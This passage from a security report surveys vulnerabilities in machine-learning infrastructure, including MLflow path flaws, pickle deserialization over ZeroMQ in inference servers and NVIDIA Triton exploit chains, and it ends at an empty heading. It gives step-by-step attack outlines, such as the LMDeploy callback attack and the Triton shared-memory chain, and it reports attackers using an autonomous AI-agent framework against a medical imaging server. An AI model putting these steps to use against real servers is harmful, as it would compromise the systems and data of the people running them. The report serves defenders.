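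It would not have helped with names that never reached the check. File names entered MLflow through requests, datasets, model sources and lists from other servers, and a developer who added a new route had to remember to protect it. A safer design puts the check inside the few functions that write and delete files, so that it runs even if a developer forgets to protect a route. This is harder for a tracker that also keeps artifacts in cloud storage, where there may be no folders on a disk to resolve. Still, the flaws that led to server takeover all ended in an operation on the server's own disk.

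JFrog counted 15 critical CVEs in MLflow over the two years to November 2024, compared with two in Jenkins, an older program that companies use to build and test software. JFrog attributes the difference to the immaturity of machine-learning software. That is probably partly right, but bounties also encouraged researchers to examine AI tools, and more scrutiny uncovers more flaws even when the software is no worse.

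### An attack on a medical imaging server

In September 2026, attackers exploited the same kind of flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source server that helps radiologists and researchers mark up medical scans with AI models. Suriq, a company that sells security monitoring, describes the flaw in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). The server took each uploaded image's name from the request, added a file extension, joined the result to its data folder and copied the file there without checking where the path led. Login was off by default, and where an administrator had turned it on, an attacker needed only an ordinary annotator's account.

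The attackers were using Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out security tests on their own. Amazon's researchers found an unprotected Cairn server and read its history, which recorded a campaign of about 48 hours against universities in East Asia (summarised in Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 013*). The agents failed to guess any passwords, even after more than 30,000 attempts on one server. They then examined the imaging server's requests and found the upload flaw, which nobody had reported. About 11 minutes after they began mapping those requests, they could write files anywhere the server's account allowed.

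Some headlines overstated this, and Reed corrects one that reported that the agents gained full control in 11 minutes. They gained control in a later session by writing commands into a file that Python runs when it starts, then asking the server to begin a training job. The job started Python, which ran the commands.

According to Suriq, the developers merged the fix into their public code on 19 October, published an advisory on 18 November and released a version containing it, 0.8.6, on 22 November. For about a month, anyone reading the code could have learned about the flaw, but users had no release that fixed it. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to address it.

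Version 0.8.6 also fixed how MONAI Label unpacked uploaded archives. Earlier versions didn't check the names of the files inside, which could also contain pairs of dots. Deep Java Library, a toolkit for running models in Java programs, had a similar flaw in 2024, The Hacker News reported. Suriq recommends upgrading directly to MONAI Label 0.8.8, which fixes two more critical flaws.

### Deletion as a harm of its own

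CVSS scores do not separate data loss from takeover very well. The MLflow flaw that let an attacker delete folders, CVE-2024-1560, has a score of 8.1 in OSV's record. So does CVE-2026-2033, with which an attacker could run code. For the deletion flaw, the analyst assumed that the attacker needed a basic account (a factor of 0.62 in place of 0.85) and counted no harm to confidentiality. For the code-execution flaw, the analyst counted every kind of harm but judged the attack to depend on conditions outside the attacker's control:

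Deletion: 2.84 + 5.18 = 8.02, which rounds up to 8.1

Code execution: 2.22 + 5.87 = 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1

On an MLflow server without a login, an attacker doesn't need the basic account. The first score would then be 9.1, higher than the second.

Attackers can also delete data without manipulating a file path. Lunary, a toolkit for monitoring applications built on language models, had an insecure direct object reference (CVE-2024-7474), a flaw in which the server receives a request containing a record's identifier but doesn't check whether the requester is allowed to access that record. According to The Hacker News, a logged-in user could view or delete users they should not have been able to access. The server has to check permission for each record, because a login requirement doesn't stop an attacker who has an account.

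Lunary lacked that check elsewhere too. BeyondMachines' *New critical vulnerabilities reported in Open Source AI/ML tools* lists a missing permission check on dataset deletion and a flaw that let a user view, change or delete prompts in any project.

AnythingLLM, which lets users ask a language model questions about their own documents, had a path traversal flaw (CVE-2024-5211) that allowed an attacker to read, delete or overwrite files, stop the service or take over an administrator's account. BeyondMachines also lists CVE-2024-3149, a server-side request forgery flaw in the feature for adding documents by link. An attacker could use it to reach an internal service and delete files.

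### What a team can restore

An administrator can usually restore an experiment or run that someone deleted through MLflow's ordinary requests. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists requests for restoring both, but none for restoring a registered model or a model version.

Deletion through a path flaw is worse, because the server removes files directly from the disk. MLflow may still have an intact record of a run whose model no longer exists. The records may also be lost, since MLflow by default keeps them in a single database file on the server's disk, and an attacker who can delete any file the server can delete could delete that database.

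A company that still has the original data, code and settings can retrain a lost model, although this takes computing time and the new weights will rarely match the old ones exactly. But storing settings is one of the purposes of an experiment tracker, and if the only copy was there, the company has lost both the model and the settings needed to retrain it. Measurements from an old run are also lost unless someone exported them or can repeat the run.

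Backups protect against most of this damage if the server cannot delete them. An attacker who can delete files through the server may also be able to delete a backup on the same disk, or a cloud copy that the server's credentials can erase. Backups of overwritten files need more care because the next backup will copy the attacker's version. A team that discovers the change late needs a copy from before the attack or a separate record of what the file should contain.

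After a leak of API keys like Weave's, the team has to cancel the keys and issue new ones. This ends the attacker's access but doesn't undo any changes the attacker made, so the team also has to check whether anyone altered a stored model before the keys were cancelled.

### Logins and path checks in MLflow today

Current versions of MLflow include the path fixes described above, but login is still optional. To turn it on, an administrator must install an extra package, set a secret key and start the server with a particular option. By default, each user can then read every experiment and model but needs the highest permission level to delete one, which limits what an ordinary account can destroy through normal requests.

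Turning on the login is not enough, because the first time an administrator does so, MLflow creates an "admin" account with a default password. MLflow publishes this password in its public guide, where it also advises changing it and notes that login attempts are not limited. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) treats the built-in password as a vulnerability with a score of 9.8 and lists it as fixed in 3.8.0rc0, but the guide still gives a default password. GitLab's records for this flaw and for CVE-2026-2033 also link to the same code change, although the flaws have little in common, so an administrator should change the password whatever the version.

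MLflow has also had the browser problem that affected Ray. Up to version 3.4.0, a malicious website could use DNS rebinding to read, change or delete experiments, according to Corgea's *MLFlow is vulnerable to DNS rebinding attacks*. Version 3.5.0 fixed this by checking the Host header, which gives the name of the site the browser requested. In a rebinding attack, the header still names the attacker's site, so MLflow can refuse the request. This check is harder to bypass than Ray's old check of the browser's name, because scripts on a web page can't change the Host header.

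By default, the check accepts the local machine and private network addresses. MLflow's *Security Configuration* warns that the check doesn't work with two alternative ways of running the server. It also doesn't replace a login, because an attacker who can reach the server without a browser can write any name in the header.

In August 2026, attackers exploited CVE-2026-64849, a server-side request forgery rather than a file-path flaw. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported that they were using it to steal credentials. According to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *CISA、MLflowの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-64849のサイバー攻撃 悪用を確認*, CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog. The report gives the flaw's score as 9.3 and advises updating to version 3.15.0. An administrator whose tracker was exposed before that update should also replace its cloud credentials, since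 a stolen key keeps working after the server is fixed.

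## Unsafe message handling copied between inference servers

MLflow's file flaws involved requests from users. An inference server for a large model also passes messages between its own processes, and developers have tended to trust these messages because outsiders are not supposed to reach them. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found at least ten model-serving programs that loaded such messages using pickle, so an attacker who could get a message to one of them could run code on its machine.

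### Why a large model needs several processes

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and many data-centre GPUs hold only 80. The server therefore divides the model among several GPUs, sometimes in different machines. In **tensor parallelism**, each GPU holds a slice of every large table of weights, does its share of each calculation and combines the result with the others'. Each GPU usually has its own process, while another process accepts customers' requests and a scheduler decides which to handle next.

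Some companies also divide the work by stage. The server first reads the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reading the prompt produces a large set of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the server needs for every token it writes. The two stages make different demands on the hardware, so **disaggregated serving** runs them on separate machines. The first machine sends its KV cache to the second, then receives a short message confirming that it can free the memory.

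Many servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. A program opens a socket, which is its end of a connection, and either listens for other programs or connects to an address where one is listening. ZeroMQ queues messages, restores broken connections and can deliver one message to many receivers. It carries only bytes, so the programmer must choose how to convert objects to bytes and back.

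The Python version of the library, pyzmq, has a function called `send_pyobj` that turns any Python object into a pickle and sends it. At the other end, `recv_pyobj` waits for a message and passes its bytes straight to the pickle loader. The programmer writes one line on each side and doesn't have to define a message format. But a malicious pickle runs its sender's code as soon as `recv_pyobj` loads it.

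### Three conditions for a takeover

An attacker can take over a server this way when three things are true:

1. The attacker can get a message to the socket.
2. The program does not check who sent the message.
3. The program loads the message with pickle.

Removing any one of them stops the attack. Developers have mostly relied on removing the first, by telling administrators to keep the internal network private.

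An administrator can follow the instructions and still leave a server exposed. vLLM used a feature called PyNcclPipe to move KV caches between machines, and its developers meant it to listen only on a private address that the administrator supplied. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the underlying PyTorch component listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, whatever address it was given. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional. In version 0.8.5, vLLM's developers restricted PyNcclPipe to the supplied address but did not replace pickle.

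The second condition is common because ZeroMQ's encryption and authentication are off unless a programmer turns them on. Oligo found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI systems were open to attack.

### ShadowMQ

Oligo's researchers first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on language models, which called `recv_pyobj` on sockets that required no login. Meta replaced pickle, and the researchers began looking for the same code elsewhere. Lumelsky (2025) reported in *ShadowMQ* that five more projects had nearly identical code. The name refers to a communication flaw that spreads when developers reuse one another's code.

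| Program | CVE | Developers' response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed and relied on a new one | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Kept pickle but signed the messages | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack | June 2025 |
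| SGLang | None listed | Made incomplete fixes | By November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | Had not fixed it | As of November 2025 |

The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular Max borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

The flaws had similar code, but some were harder to exploit than others. In vLLM, the secondary machines in a group connected to a socket on the primary machine and loaded whatever it broadcast. An attacker had to control the primary machine first, or redirect traffic on the local network so that the secondary machines received the attacker's messages. In an advisory that appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), vLLM's developers therefore called the flaw an "escalation point", a way for an intruder on one machine to take over the rest. It affected only the old engine, and only when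 tensor parallelism ran across several machines, which the developers did not expect to be common.

### Why Llama Stack's flaw has two scores

The Hacker News lists two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, without explaining the difference. The scores probably come from different versions of CVSS and different assumptions about the attack.

The scoring of a very similar flaw in KTransformers, another program for running language models, explains the higher number. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), a record published by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw's scores as 9.8 in version 3.1 and 9.3 in version 4. VulnCheck's analysts reached these scores by assuming an easy attack over the network, with no login and high harm of every kind. The same assumptions fit Llama Stack as Lumelsky describes it.

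Several sets of answers can produce 6.3. One, under version 3.1, is that the attacker needs a basic account and does only limited harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.37

The sum, 6.21, rounds up to 6.3. If the analyst did reason this way, the score is too low for a server that an outsider could reach. Llama Stack's sockets required no account, and a server takeover usually does more than limited harm.

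vLLM's lower score of 8.0 is easier to defend. The analyst assumed that the attacker was on a neighbouring network and had basic privileges, which matches the advisory's account of how an attack would work. TensorRT-LLM has two scores as well: The Hacker News gives 8.8, while Lumelsky gives 9.3. Security teams that compare these flaws by score alone may be comparing different assumptions about the network.

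### What the fixes guarantee

JSON is a text format that can hold text, numbers, true or false values, an empty value, and lists and labelled groups of these. It has no way to name a function, so a standard JSON decoder never runs code from a message. Meta's switch therefore removed the third condition. But JSON does not identify the sender, so if the socket is still open, a stranger can send a well-formed false message, such as an instruction to discard a cache that a machine still needs. The program also has to check that each message has the expected fields, because a malformed one might crash it.

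Modular chose msgpack, which stores the same kinds of values as JSON in a compact binary form that suits servers exchanging many messages. Its basic types are as safe as JSON's. Programmers can also add their own types, each with a function that rebuilds the object from raw bytes, but using msgpack doesn't ensure that this function is safe.

NVIDIA took a different approach in TensorRT-LLM and addressed the second condition. Its developers added an HMAC, a tag that proves a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The calculation uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint:

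tag = H(K₂ + H(K₁ + message))

Here K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the secret key, and the plus sign means joining data end to end. The sender attaches the tag to the message. The receiver, who has the same key, recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching tag except by guessing, and a blind guess at a 256-bit tag has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right.

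The receiver must check the tag before loading the pickle, or the protection comes too late. The tag doesn't hide the message's contents, and an eavesdropper may be able to resend an old message, though this can't introduce new commands because a trusted machine wrote the original. The larger weakness is that every machine in the group holds the key, so an intruder who takes over one can send validly signed pickles to all the others. An HMAC blocks outsiders who lack the key, but it would not have prevented the spread from machine to machine that vLLM's developers described.

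vLLM's developers decided against repairing the old engine, known as V0, because the fix would have required invasive changes and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The new engine, V1, did not have the flaw. This protected everyone who used the default, but an administrator who had kept V0 for some reason got only the advice to use a secure network. OSV lists every version from 0.5.2 until 0.10.0 as affected. A team running version 0.9 with V1 could therefore see a warning about code it did not use, while a team that had chosen V0 was in real danger.

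According to The Hacker News, the pyzmq developers also addressed the problem in their library. However, `recv_pyobj` still loaded pickles when LMDeploy's developers used it in 2026.

### SGLang after the first warning

SGLang's partial fixes left pickle in use elsewhere in the program, and researchers kept finding it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) in July, eight months after Oligo's report. The flaw, CVE-2026-14890, was in an optional backup system for models split among many machines. As in the flaws Oligo reported, the system opened a ZeroMQ socket to the network, required no login and loaded incoming data as pickle.

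It was the fourth such socket that year. The cloud security company Orca Security reported two in March, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. One was in the part that generates images and video, the other in a disaggregated-serving module, and both accepted connections from any network by default. According to CERT/CC, they were dangerous only if an administrator had enabled the relevant feature, and version 0.5.10 fixed them in April. CVE-2026-7301 followed in May. It was in the scheduler for image and video generation, which also accepted connections from any network by default, according to CERT/CC.

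SGLang's developers had also tried to filter pickles in one part of the program, using a loader with a denylist, a list of functions that a pickle may not call. The list was incomplete, and a researcher found a way around it (CVE-2026-15969). A denylist is hard to complete because it has to name every dangerous function in Python and in any library installed on the server. A list of permitted functions is safer because it blocks any function that isn't on it.

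SGLang's developers have started moving its internal messages from pickle to msgpack, and administrators can already turn pickle off with the `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` setting. However, CERT/CC reported that pickle was still on by default on 30 July 2026 and that its attempts to coordinate with the developers had failed.

It is unclear whether a current version of SGLang is safe from CVE-2026-14890. The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected, but that limit may only be the last version that someone tested. Version 0.5.15 was released on 10 July, according to SGLang's release list (2026), and CERT/CC wrote six days later that no patch existed. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890*, a page from a company that sells patching software, announces a patch but does not name the version. SGLang's developers had published eight more numbered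 releases by 30 October, and one of them may well contain the fix. Until the developers say which one does, administrators should turn the pickle setting off themselves and keep the internal ports closed to other networks.

Oligo's report lists no CVE for Sarathi-Serve, so a security team that relies on vulnerability databases may never learn of the flaw. Microsoft built Sarathi-Serve for research, so it probably has few production users, but anyone running it should assume the flaw remains unless they have checked the code.

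### KTransformers: one socket, two CVEs

KTransformers had the simplest form of the flaw. One of its operating modes started a scheduler that listened for messages on every network interface, required no authentication and loaded each message as pickle. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April, lists versions up to 0.5.3 as affected.

Three months later, VulnCheck published a second record, CVE-2026-63767, for a ZeroMQ socket on KTransformers' scheduler with the same three weaknesses. It lists versions up to 0.6.3 as affected, so an administrator who had upgraded from 0.5.3 to 0.6 in response to the first record would still have been exposed. The second record identifies the code change that fixed the flaw, which users can check for. In its assessment of 21 July, included in CIRCL's copy of the record, CISA reported no known attacks but judged that an attacker could automate exploitation.

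### LMDeploy: a server told to call its attacker

LMDeploy is an open-source toolkit for compressing and serving language models. Its flaw, CVE-2026-76850, was less obvious because the vulnerable socket did not wait for strangers to connect. (It is separate from CVE-2026-33626, an LMDeploy flaw that attackers have used.) VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes an attack on a server with disaggregated serving enabled:

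1. The attacker sends a web request asking the server to link up with a partner machine. By default, the server requires no API key for this.
2. The request includes the partner's address, which the attacker has chosen.
3. The server connects to that address and waits for messages.
4. The attacker's machine sends a pickle, and `recv_pyobj` loads it. Any code in it runs at this point.
5. Only then does the server check whether the loaded object is the kind of message it expected, a request to free part of a cache.

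Because the server opened the connection itself, a rule that let it connect only to known machines would have helped, but a firewall that blocked incoming traffic to the ZeroMQ port would not. ZeroMQ's own authentication would not have closed the gap either, according to the security site HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, because the server would have authenticated to whatever address the request named. An HMAC checked before loading should have stopped the attack, since the attacker would not have had the key.

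A researcher reported the use of pickle on 29 July 2026, and the developers released a fix in version 0.16.0 on 19 August. They replaced pickle with JSON and now check each message's fields before using it. If a message has the wrong form, the server logs it and continues, so a bad message can't stop the process that receives messages. Administrators who can't upgrade can set an API key, which keeps people without the key from making the first request. HOL warns that the key does not replace the fix. Someone who has the key could still use the flaw to take over the server.

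### LMCache: pickle inside a safe format

LMCache stores KV caches so that a server such as vLLM can reuse earlier computation when prompts begin the same way. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that inference processes reach through ZeroMQ. JFrog disclosed a vulnerability in this mode, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

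LMCache already used msgpack, the format that Modular had adopted as a fix and SGLang's developers were moving towards. But LMCache's developers had added a custom type, and the function that rebuilt objects of this type passed their bytes to pickle. The server did this while decoding the message, before checking what kind of message it was. Reviewers have to trace the bytes through every custom type to find this kind of problem, because they would miss it if they checked only which format the server used.

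The danger depends on how the cache server is set up. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but a company that wants several machines to share a cache has to open it to the network. LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters, opens it on every network connection. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach. In the official container images (ready-made packages of the program), LMCache runs as root, the account with full administrator rights.

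As of 7 October, the flaw affected every stable version from 0.3.9 to the latest, 0.5.5, and had no fix. *Lmcache*, on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, later tagged it as patched but did not name a fixed version. Administrators should treat the server as vulnerable until they can find a fixed version, and restrict its port to the local machine or a trusted network. JFrog noted that a firewall reduces the risk but does not remove it, because any machine it lets through can still run code on the server.

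Replacing pickle would not be enough to secure LMCache. The website vuln.today lists four other flaws published the same day, all exploitable without a login. One involved a management interface built to run scripts. If an administrator had enabled the interface and opened it to the network, an attacker could run commands by sending it a script, without using pickle.

### Was copying the cause?

Lumelsky attributes the problem to developers copying code without auditing it. The evidence is strong for SGLang, because the source is named in the file. SGLang's developers also acknowledge on its package page that they reused code from vLLM, LightLLM and other projects. Lumelsky reports that Modular Max also borrowed from vLLM and SGLang, but he does not quote a file that shows this.

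The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. The Hacker News calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause, but Llama Stack was only the first place where Oligo noticed the pattern. Lumelsky does not show that vLLM or NVIDIA took the code from Meta. The advisories for KTransformers, LMDeploy and LMCache do not trace those flaws to another project either, but advisories rarely cover where code came from, so copying remains possible.

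Teams may also have chosen pickle independently because it was convenient. They all wrote in Python, needed to send objects between processes and expected the network to be private. Pickle also appears in places where nobody could have copied the ZeroMQ code, which supports this explanation. vLLM's PyNcclPipe loaded pickles that arrived through a PyTorch component instead of ZeroMQ. According to CVE Reports (2026), in *CVE-2026-26220*, the inference server LightLLM loaded pickles sent over WebSockets, a standard way to keep a web connection open. vLLM's developers also used pickle over ZeroMQ in a separate feature that integrates the cache-sharing system Mooncake. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives that flaw a severity score of 9.8, and vLLM 0.8.5 fixed it.

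Copying therefore explains how the flaw reached SGLang and probably Modular Max, but not why so many teams used pickle in the first place. `recv_pyobj` is so convenient that it would have spread without anyone copying a whole file. Lumelsky adds that documentation rarely warns about it and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples. This is plausible, but he does not trace any of these flaws to such a tool.

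Making the safe choice the easy one helps prevent independent mistakes, for example with a messaging library that never loads pickles unless the programmer explicitly asks it to. To deal with copied mistakes, developers need to know who has reused their code. OSV's record for the vLLM flaw lists vLLM as the only affected package, so a tool that compares installed packages with the database would not have warned a company running SGLang. SGLang's developers had named the original project at the top of the file, and when vLLM published its advisory, that line was the best clue that SGLang needed checking too.

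## NVIDIA Triton: three small flaws that together give control of the server

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, describes three flaws in NVIDIA's inference server. None has a critical severity score, but together they could let someone without a login take over the server through ordinary requests. Triton can run a model in a separate process on the same machine. The server and that process exchange data through the machine's memory, so there is no internal network port for an attacker to find.

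### A server, a backend and a named block of memory

Triton can serve models built with many libraries. The main server accepts requests and passes each one to a backend, a component that runs a particular kind of model. The Python backend runs models written in Python, and several other backends depend on it, so a company may be using it without having chosen it.

One part of this backend belongs to the main server and handles incoming requests. The other, called the stub, is a separate process that loads the model and runs its code. The data passed between them can be large. A batch of 64 colour images, each 1,024 pixels square, takes up about 805 megabytes at four bytes per value, and copying that much between processes would slow every request.

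Processes can normally use only their own memory, but shared memory lets several of them read and write the same block. This avoids sending the data in messages, according to Python's *multiprocessing.shared_memory*. The operating system gives the block a name, and any process with the right permissions can open it by that name. Triton's Python backend creates a shared block for itself and its stub. The block holds data for the model, as well as the messages and memory addresses that the two use to coordinate.

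Triton also offers shared memory to its users. According to NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension*, a program that sends requests can create a block of memory and register it with the server. It can then tell Triton to read a model's input from that block or write the output there. To register a block, the program supplies the block's name, a starting position and a size, but nothing that shows who created it.

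The server could open the users' blocks and its own private one in the same way, so the private block was safe only while outsiders didn't know its name. Lawliet and Peng's *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server* gives an early example, in which the name ended in the number 2. By 2025, the name was practically impossible to guess. The one in Wiz's example ends in what looks like a standard random identifier, with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities. Triton's developers did not treat this longer name as a secret, although it worked like a strong password.

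### From an error message to private data

Wiz's chain begins with a request that looks like a mistake:

1. The attacker sends the Python backend a very large request, and the backend fails to enlarge its private block to hold the data.
2. The backend returns an error message that includes the block's full name.
3. The attacker registers that name through the public shared-memory feature. Triton does not check whether the block belongs to the user, and accepts it.
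4. The attacker sends ordinary requests that use the block for input or output. Triton then reads the backend's private data or writes over it on the attacker's behalf.

The error message would have been useful in a log, to show an administrator which block had run out of space. The sender only needed to know that the request was too large. A second team found what seems to be the same leak. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes it as an error message containing sensitive information.

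Removing the name from the message stops this leak, but the third step is the more serious mistake. If Triton had refused to register its own private block, the name would have been useless to the attacker. Triton also accepted registration requests from programs on other machines, even though such programs can't create a block on the server and so have little use for the feature.

### The step Wiz withheld

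Wiz outlined two ways an attacker who can change the private block could go on to gain remote code execution. The attacker could alter the memory addresses stored in the block, so that the server reads or writes elsewhere, or forge the internal messages between the backend and its stub. Wiz withheld the details, so in its published account it demonstrates control of the block but only asserts that a takeover is possible.

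Better evidence comes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for working attacks on widely used software. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that Wiz's team could not get its Triton attack working in the time allowed on 15 May. Wiz reported its chain of bugs to NVIDIA the same day. Childs also reports that Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure succeeded on 16 May with a chain of four bugs and won $30,000.

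The Zero Day Initiative later credited the same two researchers with finding the error-message leak and a flaw in Triton's handling of internal messages, in which a crafted message makes the server write past the end of the memory it set aside. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), an attacker who combines this second flaw with others can run code as root. Both flaws are probably parts of the winning chain. That chain may differ in detail from Wiz's, but it makes Wiz's claim of a full takeover much more credible.

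Four other teams broke into Triton during the three-day contest, each with a bug that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet fixed. It is unclear whether they used the same bug. Several groups had working attacks on Triton before the August patch, and criminals could have found the same bugs.

### What an intruder could take or change

According to Wiz, an intruder could steal the models, read the data users send, alter the models' answers, or use the server to attack other machines on the company's network.

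Altered answers may be the hardest to notice because the server keeps working. If a company uses Triton to sort customers' emails, an intruder could make the model mark certain fraudulent messages as harmless and leave every other answer unchanged. Reinstalling the server would stop this, but the company would still have to work out which past answers to distrust. If the intruder steals a model, the loss is permanent because the company can't make the thief delete the copy.

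An administrator can limit the damage by running Triton without root access. NVIDIA's ready-made packages include a restricted account, but the administrator has to select it when starting the server, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*. The restricted account makes it harder for an attacker to take over the rest of the machine, but it does little to protect the models and the users' data, because Triton needs access to both.

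### How separate scores hid the danger

NVIDIA assigned the chain three CVEs, one for the leak and two for reading and writing memory outside the intended area. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more flaws that NVIDIA fixed in the same release, and their scores make a useful comparison:

| CVE | What the flaw allows | Score |
|---|---|---|
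| CVE-2025-23320 | Learning the private block's name | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23319 | Writing outside the intended memory | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Reading outside the intended memory | 5.9 |
| CVE-2025-23310 | Crashing the server, possibly running code | 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-23311 | Crashing the server, possibly running code | 9.8 |

The 8.1 score already includes high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CVE-2025-23319*, a record from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI), shows that the analyst lowered the score because the attack was complex. The analyst may have been referring to the attacker's need to know the block's name. If so, the leak removes that difficulty, and the CVSS formula gives 9.8 for the two flaws together.

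The leak's score of 7.5, calculated earlier, is based only on harm to confidentiality, although the name of a memory block is of almost no use to an attacker who can't do anything with it. The score is arguably too high for the leak alone and too low for the leak combined with the missing ownership check.

An engineer at Trail of Bits found the two flaws with CVSS scores of 9.8 during a training exercise in their first month at the company. Triton reserved working memory based on how many pieces a request was stored in, with no upper limit, so a sender could make it reserve too much and crash. The engineer tried many variations but found no way to run code. Trail of Bits still considers code execution realistic, citing Wiz's result. If a crash is the worst outcome, however, the score is 7.5.

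A security team that patched in order of score would therefore have patched the takeover chain after two flaws whose finder had only managed to crash the server. The order didn't matter here, because one upgrade fixed all five flaws. It would matter if the fixes had come in separate releases, or if the team as a rule postponed all flaws scored below 9 until the next scheduled update.

### A log file that could become a program

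An earlier Triton flaw could be exploited on its own. Lawliet and Peng found that anyone who could send requests to the server could set its log file to any file the server could write to. Triton's log included text from incoming requests, so an attacker could set a start-up script as the log file, then send a request containing a command for the machine to run later.

According to MITRE's record of this flaw, *CVE-2024-0087* (2024), Triton added its log entries to the end of an existing file, so the script's original contents survived. The record lists versions 22.09 to 24.03 as affected, and version 24.04 contains the fix.

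Triton's log-file setting worked as its developers intended, unlike the MLflow checks described earlier, which attackers could get around. An administrator might have good reasons to move a log. The mistake was to let anyone who could send a request change the setting, on a server that required no login by default. Like the log-file setting, the shared-memory feature accepted a name from an unauthenticated user and opened whatever it referred to, using the server's own permissions.

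Protect AI (2024) gives the log-file flaw a score of 9.0, on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges. On a server without a login, the attacker needs no privileges, and the same scoring formula gives the maximum of 10.

Lawliet and Peng also reported a flaw in the shared-memory feature, CVE-2024-0088. Triton did not check the starting position that a user supplied, so a request could make it write outside the block. They demonstrated this by registering the Python backend's private block by name, as Wiz later did. Vulners lists the flaw with a score of only 5.5, which assumes that the attack is difficult and requires high privileges. The demonstration also exposed the missing ownership check, but the CVE's description covers only improper memory access.

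### Fixes since August 2025

NVIDIA released the fix for Wiz's chain on 4 August 2025, 81 days after the report. Administrators need version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* lists 17 CVEs that NVIDIA disclosed at the time. NVIDIA had already fixed eight of them in versions 25.05 and 25.06.

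The next release, version 25.08, fixed another flaw affecting the private block, which suggests that 25.07 had left some way of reaching it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an attacker who finds the Python backend's shared memory and corrupts its contents. The record classifies the flaw as improper access control, which fits a missing ownership check better than the descriptions of Wiz's three CVEs do. It gives a score of 7.5 and mentions only denial of service, meaning that the server stops working. Version 25.08 also fixed CVE-2025-23316, a separate code-execution flaw in the Python backend, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*.

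NVIDIA's deployment guide advises administrators to put Triton behind a gateway, a server that checks requests before passing them on. Triton can also require a secret for chosen groups of requests. Customers who only want answers from a model don't need to register memory or move the log, so an administrator can block those requests. Blocking them would have stopped Wiz's chain at the third step, even if the name had leaked.

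Such restrictions work only if Triton enforces them on every route into the server. In May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24207, which let attackers bypass authentication through an alternate path. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists code execution as a possible result. All versions before 26.03 are affected, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026). A gap remained in the code for SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, where Triton did not enforce the restriction on inference requests in one route until release 26.07, according to NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07*.

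Other bulletins from 2026 mostly describe ways to crash Triton. In April, NVIDIA disclosed five flaws, four of high severity, and heise online's *AI Tools* reported no signs of attacks. August's bulletin covered five more, including three path traversals, which NVIDIA fixed in version 26.06, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). One of these, CVE-2026-47627, scores 9.8 in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47627* (2026), although the description mentions only denial of service. Either NVIDIA expected worse harm than it described, or the score is too high.

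The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), published on 9 September, lists further flaws affecting versions up to and including 26.06, so administrators need a later release. The notes for 26.07 also warn about vulnerabilities in Ray and vLLM's old V0 engine, and advise users to keep both away from untrusted networks.

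## Memory errors in vLLM and llama.cpp

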